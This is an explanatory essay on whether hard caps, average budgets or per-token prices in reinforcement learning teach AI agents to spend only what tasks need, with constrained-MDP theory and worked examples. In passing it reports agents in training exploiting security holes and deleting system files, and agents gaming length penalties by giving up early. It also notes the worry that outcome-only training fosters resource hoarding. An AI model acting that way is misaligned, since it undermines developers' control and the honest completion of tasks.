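# Do hard resource caps teach AI agents to spend up to the limit or to use only what they need?

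## Hard caps, prices and what would count as restraint

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Developers now train most capable language models partly in this way, and the resulting models can use a lot of computation on one question. The two basic ways to limit this are to set a hard cap, which is a ceiling on the total beyond which the attempt fails, or to charge a price for every unit, starting with the first. A cap puts no price on computation below the ceiling, which raises the question of whether a model under a cap learns to stop when it has done enough or only learns where the ceiling is.

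### Tokens, tool calls and episodes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. It stops when it generates a special end marker, so training can change when it stops. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer.

Reasoning models often write far more than a question needs, which researchers call overthinking. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys the problem and concludes that the best length differs from task to task. *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) reports that a small reasoning model can write over 6,000 tokens on problems from a standard mathematics collection, where human solutions average around 200.

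An agent is a model that works over many turns. At each turn it may make tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a search engine or a calendar, and then read the results. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the opening prompt until the agent declares itself finished or something outside ends the run. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, measure an episode's resource use in tokens (including thinking), executed tool calls, and steps, meaning turns. The choice of unit matters because one step can include several tool calls, so an agent that is short of steps can make more calls in each.

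### Training on correct answers alone

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this training as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the process must end at a horizon, the maximum response length. In the simplest scheme, the model receives a reward only at the end, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The horizon is a hard cap, so every such training run already has one, though not all are tight enough to matter.

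*VeriGate* (2026) summarises a common algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses and a checker scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

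None of this penalizes length. Where longer reasoning raises the chance of a right answer, longer responses win more of these comparisons and become more common. But *STRIDE* (2026) points out that because GRPO credits the response as a whole, it may also reward redundant reasoning if the final answer is right. The original formula also averages each response's contribution over its tokens, so a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Lamb and colleagues use a variant without this averaging, because the bias can encourage failed attempts to grow longer. Not all the extra length is waste, though. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), dropping a length penalty made reasoning 40% longer and also more accurate.

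For agents, the same incentive applies to more than text. An agent rewarded only for the outcome of a long task loses nothing by running one more search or requesting more memory than it needs, and either might help. Some people worry that such training teaches agents to gather and use resources routinely, and that the habit could persist beyond the training tasks. The worry draws on an older argument in AI safety that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. It is based more on reasoning about incentives than on observed behavior. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes agents in training that exploited security holes and deleted system files, but this is poor evidence of hoarding because it shows cheating and carelessness instead.

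### Four instruments

Telling a model its limit has little effect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, whose training reward covered only correctness and format, did not reliably keep to a budget in its prompt. The limit has to be part of the reward. Here $c$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the response (for an agent, it can also be the number of calls or steps). Training on correctness alone uses the reward $r = c$.

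A hard cap limits use in one episode to $B$:

$$r = c \ \text{ if } n \le B, \qquad r = 0 \ \text{ if } n > B$$

The usual way to enforce a cap on text is truncation, which stops the response at $B$ tokens and scores whatever is there. The model has normally not reached its answer by then, so the score is usually a failure. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, count such responses as wrong. Another option is to let the run continue past $B$ but give it no reward. Lamb and colleagues call truncation Trunc and this second method Gate. Gate also gives the model a training signal about what it does after the limit, which Trunc can't provide because the response ends there.

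A length target rewards the model for matching a number of tokens $T$:

$$r = c - \alpha\,|n - T|$$

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) write $T$ into the prompt and set $\alpha$ to 0.0003. Suppose the target is 3,600 tokens and the problem needs 600. A correct answer in 600 tokens scores $1 - 0.0003 \times 3{,}000 = 0.1$. The same answer with 3,000 tokens of padding scores 1. They also train a variant, L1-Max, in which the number in the prompt is a maximum. Its reward is still not a hard cap in the sense above, because a correct answer can earn more by using fewer tokens than the maximum, and the reward does not drop straight to zero for a small overrun.

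An average budget $\bar B$ limits mean use across many tasks and leaves any single response free to exceed it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, choose an average because an olympiad problem normally needs more tokens than simple arithmetic, so hard problems may use more if easy ones use less. The textbook way to turn this into a reward for one response is

$$r = c - \lambda\,(n - \bar B), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

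where the training program raises $\lambda$ whenever mean length is above $\bar B$ and lowers it, if necessary to zero, when mean length is below.

A marginal price subtracts a fixed amount $p$ for every token, starting with the first:

$$r = c - p\,n$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, a price creates the same incentives as the average budget, because the extra term $\lambda \bar B$ is the same for every response and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. With a price, the developer sets $p$ and total use can vary, whereas with an average budget the developer sets the total and the price adjusts.

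Training for commercial models already penalizes resource use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* deducts reward in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens, up to a maximum, and the deduction per token falls as the user requests more effort. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists a penalty on tool calls among the training settings for a family of open models. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) combines a cap with an incentive to use less. It gives search agents a budget and includes a reward for correct answers that is proportional to the share of the budget left unspent.

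If a training group has four correct responses of 500, 900, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, all four earn a reward of 1 under a cap of 4,000 tokens. GRPO trains on differences in reward within a group, so the model learns nothing about length from these responses. With a price of 0.0001 per token, the rewards are 0.95, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.70, and training moves the model towards the two shortest responses.

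### Saturation, restraint and three tests

Saturation means that resource use rises to the allowance whether or not the task needs it. Restraint means stopping when further use would add little or nothing to the task, even though the allowance permits more. Both describe behaviour, so an observer can check them without a theory of what goes on inside the model. The observer has to consider accuracy as well as response length, because a model that gives up early also writes short responses, and a hard problem may need the whole allowance.

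Suppose a developer has trained an agent under a cap of 4,000 tokens and gives it a problem for which 600 tokens are plenty. Three tests distinguish saturation from restraint in the trained agent, and none requires further training.

Another test is to raise the allowance while holding the task fixed. If the agent gets 16,000 tokens for the same problem, a saturating agent's use climbs towards 16,000 with no gain in accuracy, while a restrained agent still stops near 600. The agent needs some way to detect the new limit, normally a line in the prompt; otherwise steady use may just be a habit formed under the old one. It also helps if the original limit was binding, meaning the agent would have earned more reward without it on at least some tasks. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used a median of 420 thinking tokens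 per turn with 32,000 available and 387 with 4,000. This looks like restraint, but turns rarely came near either limit.

One test is to remove the cap and run the same problem with no limit except what the hardware imposes. A saturating agent carries on well past 4,000 tokens, checking and rechecking, while a restrained agent stops near 600 as before. This test is necessary because a truncated run cannot exceed its limit, whatever the agent has learned. Lamb and colleagues say that compliance during training in their own Trunc condition is no evidence that the agent would stop without the cutoff. Average lengths under a tight cap are just as uninformative. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) notes that when a limit cuts off most responses, the averages for two versions of a model converge regardless of how the versions differ.

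One test of restraint is to keep the cap at 4,000 tokens but give the agent an easier problem that needs only 100. A saturating agent still uses close to 4,000, while a restrained agent drops to about 100. This test also catches an agent that has settled into writing 3,900 tokens every time. That agent can pass for restrained if the only change is to raise or remove the cap, because its usage stays at 3,900, but it also writes 3,900 tokens on the easy problem.

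Real agents will fall somewhere between spending up to the limit and using only what they need, so it is useful to measure how much their use and accuracy rise when the allowance quadruples.

### Can a cap teach restraint?

The argument against caps is that they don't penalise use below the limit, so nothing in the reward favours 600 tokens over 3,900 when both give the right answer. Huang and colleagues criticise fixed budgets in general for being too tight on hard problems while still allowing excess on simple ones. The theory of constrained decision processes also supports the argument, since under certain conditions an optimal agent whose cap binds will use all of it. On this view, a cap teaches an agent how much it may use, and only a price on use rewards stopping early.

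Defenders of caps can reply that capped models do produce shorter responses in practice, often averaging well below the limit, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues found with truncation. One plausible reason is that lengths vary between attempts. A model whose responses average 3,900 tokens under a cap of 4,000 will often overrun and fail, so a lower average is safer. This is compatible with the case against caps, which concerns the policy that would earn the most reward rather than the policies that training reaches.

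A cap can also give a model a reason to save tokens before it reaches the limit if several tasks share the cap. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives a model, for example, three problems and 5,120 tokens for all of them. Individual tokens aren't penalized, but rambling on an early problem may leave a later one unfinished. A sequel, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), calculates this loss by comparing a concise and a verbose response that are equally accurate on the problems both complete. The concise response gains the summed probability of success on the extra problems it completes, divided by the number of problems in the batch. If the verbose response completes just as many problems, its extra length isn't penalized. The original paper reports that the token savings carry over to problems given one at a time. A defender of caps needs that result, though a budget shared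 across a batch already somewhat resembles an average budget.

An agent can also game a price by giving up early. Under $r = c - pn$, an immediate wrong answer scores roughly 0, and a correct answer scores less than 0 once $n$ exceeds $1/p$. Whenever the chance of success is smaller than the price of the attempt, the best policy is to give up at once. *HMPO* (2026) warns that naive length penalties encourage short wrong answers, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that a plain linear price made responses extremely short. A cap doesn't create this incentive, because a short wrong answer scores the same 0 as a long one.

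Arora and Zanette (2025) address this problem in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* by penalizing only correct responses for length, and scaling the penalty so that a long correct answer still scores higher than any wrong one. Hard caps can also cause problems in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that a training run with hard truncation collapsed, while training with soft penalties did not.

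## When the best policy spends its whole budget

The theoretical case against caps starts from a theorem that if a limit keeps an agent from earning more reward, the agent's best policy uses the whole limit. The proof applies to limits on average use. A hard cap on each episode requires a different argument, which leads to a weaker conclusion.

### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the two together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process attaches a cost to each action as well, and limits the expected total. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In the notation of *Constrained Policy Optimization*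 (2017), with a single limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected cost and $d$ is the limit. If every token costs 1, $J_C$ is the mean length of a response across all tasks, and $d$ is an average budget. The general problem allows several limits at once, for example one on tokens and one on tool calls.

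### Why a binding budget runs out

Let $\pi_0$ be a policy that earns the most reward when there is no limit. Suppose that $\pi_0$ costs more than $d$ and that every policy within the budget earns less than $\pi_0$. Then every optimal policy for the constrained problem costs exactly $d$. The proof shows that a policy with budget left over can always be improved:

1. Take any policy $\pi$ that costs less than $d$, say $d - s$.
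2. Before each episode, toss a biased coin. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, follow $\pi_0$ for the whole episode; otherwise follow $\pi$.
3. The expected reward of this mixture is $J_R(\pi) + \varepsilon\,[J_R(\pi_0) - J_R(\pi)]$. The bracket is positive, so the mixture earns more than $\pi$.
4. The expected cost of the mixture is $d - s + \varepsilon\,[J_C(\pi_0) - (d - s)]$. This stays within $d$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most $s / [J_C(\pi_0) - d + s]$, which is greater than zero.
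5. So $\pi$ was not optimal. Only a policy that spends the whole budget can be.

A coin toss before the episode is legitimate, even though a policy is supposed to choose actions state by state. Szepesvári (2020) explains why in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Expected reward and expected cost depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a policy without any memory of the coin can reproduce those frequencies. In each state, it takes each action with the same probability as the mixture does when it visits that state.

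The theorem applies only when every policy within the budget earns less than $\pi_0$. This condition can fail when reward depends only on the final answer, because a solution of 600 tokens and one of 6,000 may both earn 1. The long solution is then an unconstrained optimum that exceeds a budget of 4,000, but the limit is slack because the short solution earns just as much. A model may write 600 tokens or 3,900 and be equally optimal.

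Xiao, Lv and colleagues (2019) miss this condition in *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing*. They study how a payment company should hand out coupons, and infer that the budget has a positive shadow price whenever the policy that always picks the costliest action would overspend. This inference is mostly safe if bigger coupons always win more customers. But almost any language model could overspend by rambling, which doesn't show that it would earn more reward by doing so. Whether the budget has a positive shadow price depends on how much the reward-maximising policy needs.

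### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the limit into a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The result is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a policy within the budget, the lowest value of $L$ over all $\lambda \ge 0$ is $J_R(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda = 0$. For a policy that overspends, $L$ falls without limit as $\lambda$ rises. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the solution to the constrained problem.

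Under mild conditions, there is also a single Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ at which the maximum of $L$ over all policies equals the best reward the budget allows. This equality means there is no duality gap. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, rely on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to use strictly less than the limit. If a language model can answer immediately, it meets this condition for any reasonable token budget. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that under suitable conditions the gap is also zero for problems with total costs.

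If there is no gap, an optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\lambda^*\,(J_C(\pi^*) - d) = 0$$

By complementary slackness, either the price $\lambda^*$ is zero or the policy $\pi^*$ spends the whole budget. Let $V(d)$ be the best reward available with budget $d$. It equals the highest value of $L$ at $\lambda^*$, so it is at least $J_R(\pi^*) + \lambda^*(d - J_C(\pi^*))$. Since $J_R(\pi^*)$ equals $V(d)$, the second term cannot be positive. It cannot be negative either, because $\pi^*$ stays within the budget, so it is zero. A zero price would make $V(d)$ equal the reward of $\pi_0$, which the theorem's condition rules out, so $\pi^*$ must spend the whole budget.

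Conversely, *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) shows that a policy is optimal if it respects the limit, satisfies complementary slackness, and maximises reward minus price times cost in the states it reaches.

The multiplier is also called the shadow price, because it measures what extra budget is worth. A policy that is best for some other budget $d'$ is still a candidate when the agent maximises $L$ at $\lambda^*$, which gives

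$$V(d') \le V(d) + \lambda^*\,(d' - d)$$

On a plot of the best expected reward against the budget, a straight line of slope $\lambda^*$ touches the curve at $d$ and never passes below it. Where the curve is smooth, $\lambda^*$ is its slope, so one more token of budget adds about $\lambda^*$ to expected reward. The curve rises less and less steeply because mixing the best policies for a small and a large budget earns at least the average of their rewards. Once the budget is large enough to earn the maximum reward, the curve goes flat and $\lambda^*$ falls to zero.

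The shadow price also shows where the budget should go. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) considers an employment agency deciding which jobseekers to send on a training course. If only the budget binds, the best rule is to admit everyone whose expected gain is at least the shadow price times the cost of the place. By the same reasoning, an agent with a token budget should keep working on a problem only while each further token raises its chance of success by at least $\lambda^*$.

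An agent can use its whole average budget without waste, and doing so is not saturation. An optimal agent with a binding average budget stops early on easy tasks because the tokens it saves there improve results more on hard ones. Its mean use equals the budget exactly, even though it holds back on every task.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. In a small problem there are only so many of these, and none of them may cost exactly $d$. If a quick method costs less than the budget and a thorough one costs more, the agent can hit the budget by using each some of the time. *Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices* (2016) gives the proportion for phones that ration the use of their sensors. With $C_{\text{low}}$ and $C_{\text{high}}$ as the costs of the two methods, the probability of choosing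 the cheaper one is

$$\frac{C_{\text{high}} - d}{C_{\text{high}} - C_{\text{low}}}$$

An optimal mixture needs only a few policies. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) finds that with one limit, the unconstrained policy is optimal if it fits the budget, and otherwise a mixture of at most two deterministic policies is. For several limits, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) needs at most one more policy than the number of limits that bind, with a single random choice among them at the start. An agent for which token and tool-call limits both bind could therefore use just three policies. If the agent randomises state by state instead, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run averages, it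 needs to do so in at most $K$ states. This randomisation is no obstacle for language models, which normally sample their tokens at random.

Szepesvári illustrates the need for randomness with an example that has two states, left and right, and counts only the first step. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which scores nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of reward but scores −1 on a second measure, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right has no choice and scores 1 on both. If two thirds of the episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right in half of those episodes. It would break the limit if it always moved, and would earn only half as much reward if it never did.

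The best choice on the left depends on how often episodes start on the right, because those episodes build up the credit that moving uses. An average token budget works the same way, so how long a model should spend on a hard problem depends on how many easy ones come with it.

### Why a price cannot fully replace a budget

Szepesvári's essay is about a broader question, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis that any goal can be understood as maximising the sum of a single reward. Constraints seem to fit this hypothesis easily, because one can find the multiplier $\lambda^*$, subtract $\lambda^*$ times the constrained quantity from the reward, and solve the resulting problem without any limit.

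Szepesvári calls this the scalarization fallacy. A problem with a single reward and no limit always has a deterministic optimum, so replacing the limit with a penalty on spending can produce the wrong policy when every deterministic policy is suboptimal for the constrained problem. At the penalty rate $\lambda^*$, the quick method, the thorough method and all their mixtures score the same. Only one of those mixtures spends exactly $d$, and the agent earns nothing extra for choosing it. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

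In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a patrolling robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can guarantee that a robot learns to do this. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that for some goals, no fixed reward has exactly the right set of optimal policies. They instead change the reward during training, so that the average of the policies approaches a solution even if no single policy does.

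For token budgets, this difference between a penalty on use and a budget is probably small. It matters most when an agent has only a few methods to choose from and they use very different amounts of a resource. A model that faces thousands of problems of varying difficulty can adjust its average output length in small steps, so a slight change in the penalty should change its token use only slightly. The more important difference is what happens to the penalty as the model learns.

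### How training finds the price

Developers don't know $\lambda^*$ in advance. Dual ascent finds it by repeated adjustment:

1. Choose a starting multiplier, often zero, and train the policy for a while on reward minus $\lambda$ per unit of cost.
2. Measure the mean cost over recent episodes, $\hat{C}$.
3. Update the multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d))$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The price rises if the agent has overspent and falls if it has underspent.
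4. Return to training with the new price.

*LACONIC* applies this method to the length of language-model responses. It relies on the fact that an optimal agent never spends more when the price goes up, for which Xiao and colleagues give a short proof. Let policy $a$ be optimal at a high price $\lambda_a$ and policy $b$ at a low price $\lambda_b$. At price $\lambda_a$, policy $a$ does at least as well as $b$, and at price $\lambda_b$, policy $b$ does at least as well as $a$. Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

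$$(\lambda_a - \lambda_b)\,(J_C(a) - J_C(b)) \le 0$$

so $a$ costs no more than $b$. The same fact allows a faster search, which Xiao and colleagues prefer: try a price, see whether the agent overspends, and halve the range of possible prices each time.

Suppose that a model under dual ascent learns to reason more concisely. Its mean length falls below the budget, so the training program lowers the penalty per token. Reasoning that previously added too little reward to justify the penalty becomes worthwhile, and token use rises until it reaches the budget again. If the model can't turn extra tokens into reward, the penalty instead falls to zero, and the model is back to training on correctness alone, with nothing to discourage padding. A fixed penalty stays the same however concise the model becomes, so it keeps discouraging padding and the savings are permanent.

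Dual ascent also has trouble converging. The best choice switches from the thorough method to the quick one as the multiplier rises past $\lambda^*$, so a policy that adapts fully to each new multiplier jumps back and forth between them. Szepesvári shows this in a simulation with one state and two actions, and recommends updating the multiplier faster than the policy, whereas most published methods do the reverse. Even then, the simulated policy oscillates and converges slowly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps updating the multiplier while it acts will meet its requirements in the long run and earn close to the best possible reward, but they warn that the policy at any one moment has no such guarantee. A developer who stops training and releases the latest version might therefore get a model that uses too little or too much of the resource. *Last-Iterate Convergent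 Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) addresses this problem with methods whose final policy converges.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compared an adjustable penalty multiplier with fixed ones on six simulated robots. The robots had to move forward while keeping the average torque of their motors below 25%. The table gives the average torque after training, in per cent.

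| Robot | No price | Price 0.00001 | Price 0.1 | Price 100 | Adjustable multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4 | 37.4 | 32.8 | 2.4 | 24.0 |
| Walker2d | 24.6 | 28.4 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 25.2 |
| Hopper | 31.5 | 31.4 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 26.0 |
| Humanoid | 28.6 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8 | 40.8 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 26.7 |
| Ant | 36.7 | 35.9 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 15.2 |

With the adjustable multiplier, five of the six robots ended within two percentage points of the limit, as the theory predicts for a binding budget. With fixed multipliers, results ranged from 2.4% to 40.8%, and the same multiplier affected different robots very differently.

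The exceptions show how far trained policies can be from the optimum. Walker2d met the limit with no torque penalty and earned a reward of 3,364, so its limit was slack and the ideal multiplier was zero. Training with the adjustable multiplier still reduced its reward to 592. Humanoid used more torque with a penalty multiplier of 100 than with none, which could not happen if both policies were optimal. Ant used only 15.2% and earned about 1,032, while its unpenalised policy earned 1,313. By the coin-toss argument, using the unpenalised policy in 45% of episodes and the penalised one in the rest would have raised the reward to about 1,158 and kept average torque just under 25%. The theorem rules out underspending like Ant's only at the optimum, so an agent that stays below its budget may do so because training hasn't found a better policy, not because it has learned restraint.

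### Averages and single episodes

A limit on expected cost can rule out an option in one episode because of what happens in others. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by the operations researcher Moshe Haviv in which bad events may occur at most 12.5% of the time on average. Half of all episodes end up in a region where the rate is 20%, whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent can choose an option that pays $20 per step with a rate of 10%, or a safer one that pays $10. The agent has to refuse the better-paid option, even though it is within the limit on its own, because averaging its 10% with the 20% in the other episodes gives an overall rate of 15%.

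Chong and colleagues add an example in which the allowance becomes far too generous. A person wants to limit the average risk of going broke to 30% and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because winning is so rare that whatever happens afterwards hardly affects the average. Similarly, an average token budget allows an agent to use an enormous number of tokens on a rare kind of task. Such a budget controls a developer's total bill but offers little protection against a single runaway episode.

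Haviv's remedy is a limit that must hold in every run instead of on average. No policy could satisfy such a limit in his example, because half of the runs exceed it whatever the policy does. An agent with a token cap doesn't have this problem, since it can always stop before reaching it.

### A cap on every episode

The theorem's proof does not work for a hard cap. Mixing in a little of the unconstrained policy keeps average spending within the limit, but the agent exceeds the cap and fails in the episodes where it follows that policy. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) likewise argues that when a limit must hold on every path, randomising at one step brings no benefit because it only moves the violation to a later step.

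The standard treatment makes the remaining budget part of the state. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the agent's answer is correct if it submits in state $s$, and let $b$ be the number of further steps it can afford after setting aside enough to write the answer. The value of being in this position is

$$W(s, b) = \max\{\, q(s),\ \mathbb{E}[W(s', b - 1)] \,\}, \qquad W(s, 0) = q(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after one more step. The agent can submit now, for $q(s)$, or continue with one unit less. Since $q(s)$ doesn't depend on $b$, an agent that submits with 3,000 tokens to spare gets exactly the same reward as one that submits with none. Another search is worth making if it improves the expected result at all, even by one in a million.

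A capped agent need not always reach its cap. If the answer is already certain, further steps gain nothing, so stopping is as good as continuing. If the only useful action left needs more than the remaining budget, some of the budget goes unused. An additional step can also do harm, for example when a model reconsiders a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. An agent that can ignore an unhelpful search result avoids this risk. The pressure to spend up to the cap should therefore be greatest on tasks where some doubt always remains, such as open-ended research, and weakest where the agent can verify its answer.

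A cap does give the agent a reason to economise in the middle of an episode. One more unit of budget is worth $W(s, b) - W(s, b-1)$, which is positive if the agent may need it later. So a good policy skips a weak search if it would use up budget needed for a stronger one. But this is only a reason to save budget for better uses, and it disappears once none remain.

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, in which three agents gather evidence from a database of linked facts to answer a question. The state includes their remaining budgets for edits, steps and tokens, and an episode ends when all three agents stop or any budget runs out. The agents are meant to continue only if another step is worth the resources it uses. They learn this rule from training, which also limits expected resource use and penalizes each unit used through Lagrange multipliers. The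 cutoff cannot teach the rule because it gives unused budget no value.

A developer can get the same effect by rewarding unspent budget. If the reward is $c + \kappa\,(B - n)$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of units used and $B$ is the cap, the agent should continue only while each further unit adds at least $\kappa$ to its chance of success. Since $\kappa B$ is constant, this is equivalent to a penalty of $\kappa$ for each unit used, and giving up at once can again be the best policy on a hard problem.

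*One Policy, Any Budget* gives the bonus only for correct answers. An agent that is almost sure of its answer therefore loses nearly the full bonus on each further unit it spends. An agent with no idea of the answer has no bonus to lose, so it should keep trying as long as there is any chance of success. This reward teaches the agent to stop once it has solved a problem, but on problems where it has no idea of the answer, it has the same incentive to use the whole budget as it would under a plain cap.

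## The same tasks under a cap, an average budget and a price

A small invented example shows how differently the three rules treat the same work. An agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers. After $n$ tokens, its chance of having the right answer is

$$q_{\text{easy}}(n) = 1 - e^{-n/200}, \qquad q_{\text{hard}}(n) = 0.8\,(1 - e^{-n/2000})$$

A correct answer earns 1. The agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones but can't check its answers, so it has to decide how long to work before submitting. With 1,000 tokens it solves 99% of easy tasks and 31% of hard ones. However long it works, it never solves more than 80% of the hard ones. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real model.

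### One total, three rules

Suppose each token costs 0.0001. The agent should continue until the next token adds less than that to its chance of success, which means solving $q'(n) = 0.0001$ for each kind of task:

$$\tfrac{1}{200}\,e^{-n/200} = 0.0001 \;\Rightarrow\; n = 200 \ln 50 \approx 782$$

$$\tfrac{0.8}{2000}\,e^{-n/2000} = 0.0001 \;\Rightarrow\; n = 2000 \ln 4 \approx 2{,}773$$

At these lengths it solves 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, or 79% overall, using about 1,777 tokens on average.

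If a hard cap of 1,777 tokens per task replaces the price, the agent uses all 1,777 on both easy and hard tasks, because each token slightly improves its chances and carries no penalty. Success on easy tasks rises to almost 100%, but on hard tasks it falls to 47%. The overall rate is about 74%, five percentage points lower than with the price, for the same total number of tokens. To get back to 79%, the developer would have to raise the cap to about 2,580 and pay for 45% more tokens.

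An average budget of 1,777 gives exactly the same solution as the price, with a shadow price of 0.0001. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* to decide how many answers a model should generate for each question before taking a majority vote. They search for the price at which average use meets the budget, then train a small classifier to predict the best number of answers for a new question. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 reached 57.5% accuracy with an average of 2.7 answers per question, compared with 53.4% when about 3 per question were allocated at random.

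The optimum under the cap is a poor guide to how strongly training pushes a model towards it. On a hard task, the last 100 tokens before the cap add 1.7 percentage points to the success rate. On an easy task, they add about one success in 11,000 attempts, far too few for GRPO to detect by comparing a handful of responses. A real model trained under this cap would probably use all the tokens allowed on hard tasks and fewer on easy ones. How many fewer would depend on its token use before training.

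### Real success curves

*CODA* (2026) reports that the gain from further tokens fades much faster on easy questions, as in the example. It describes giving hard questions more tokens as charging them a lower price, but in the example a single price already gives hard tasks three and a half times as many tokens as easy ones.

The exponential curves in the example are too simple at the start. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, capped models at a range of lengths and found S-shaped curves, with accuracy near zero until there is room for a solution, then a sharp rise, then a plateau. Exponential curves also imply that responses still running reach a correct answer at a constant rate. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, studied responses from ten model configurations to 2,787 competition problems and found that this rate rose early and then fell.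 Assuming a constant rate made predictions only about 3% worse overall, but much too optimistic for short budgets. It gave an 8% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed within 128 tokens, when the actual figure was below 1%.

A slow start makes giving up more attractive under a price. Suppose the hard task needs a preparatory phase that doesn't raise the chance of success, after which the curve is the same as before. The price applies to this phase too, so once it is longer than about 3,230 tokens, the total charge exceeds the expected reward of 0.6 and the agent's best policy is to give up at once. The agent has to compare the whole attempt with not trying, so it can't find this policy by looking only at the value of the next token.

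In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build such a comparison into a system that divides tokens among problems. The system estimates how many tokens each problem needs, finds the price at which total demand equals the budget, and gives no tokens to problems that aren't worth the price. The table compares the system's accuracy (%) with that of an equal cap on every problem.

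| Problems | Tokens per problem, on average | Equal cap | Priced allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | 256 | 9.0 | 33.0 |
| Mostly easy | 2,048 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Mostly hard | 256 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Mostly hard | 2,048 | 11.4 | 12.8 |

The priced allocation helps most when tokens are scarce, and much of its advantage comes from giving up on some problems. The results support the argument about allocation, but they don't show what a model would learn if it were charged for tokens, because the language model is unchanged.

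### When the tasks or the stakes change

The priced agent and the average-budget agent behave identically on the original mix of tasks but differently when the mix changes. The following figures assume that training has adapted the agents to each new mix. An agent with fixed weights might keep its old lengths.

If all the tasks become easy, the priced agent still uses 782 tokens on each. The average-budget agent no longer has hard tasks to save tokens for, so it uses 1,777 on each. It uses more than twice as many tokens as the priced agent, and its success rate is two percentage points higher. The shadow price has fallen to about 0.0000007, less than a hundredth of its former level, and the average-budget agent is now as wasteful as the capped one.

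If all the tasks become hard, the average-budget agent has to cut back to 1,777 tokens per task and solves 47% of them. The priced agent still spends 2,773 tokens per task and solves 60%, but the developer's bill is 56% higher than under the original mix of tasks.

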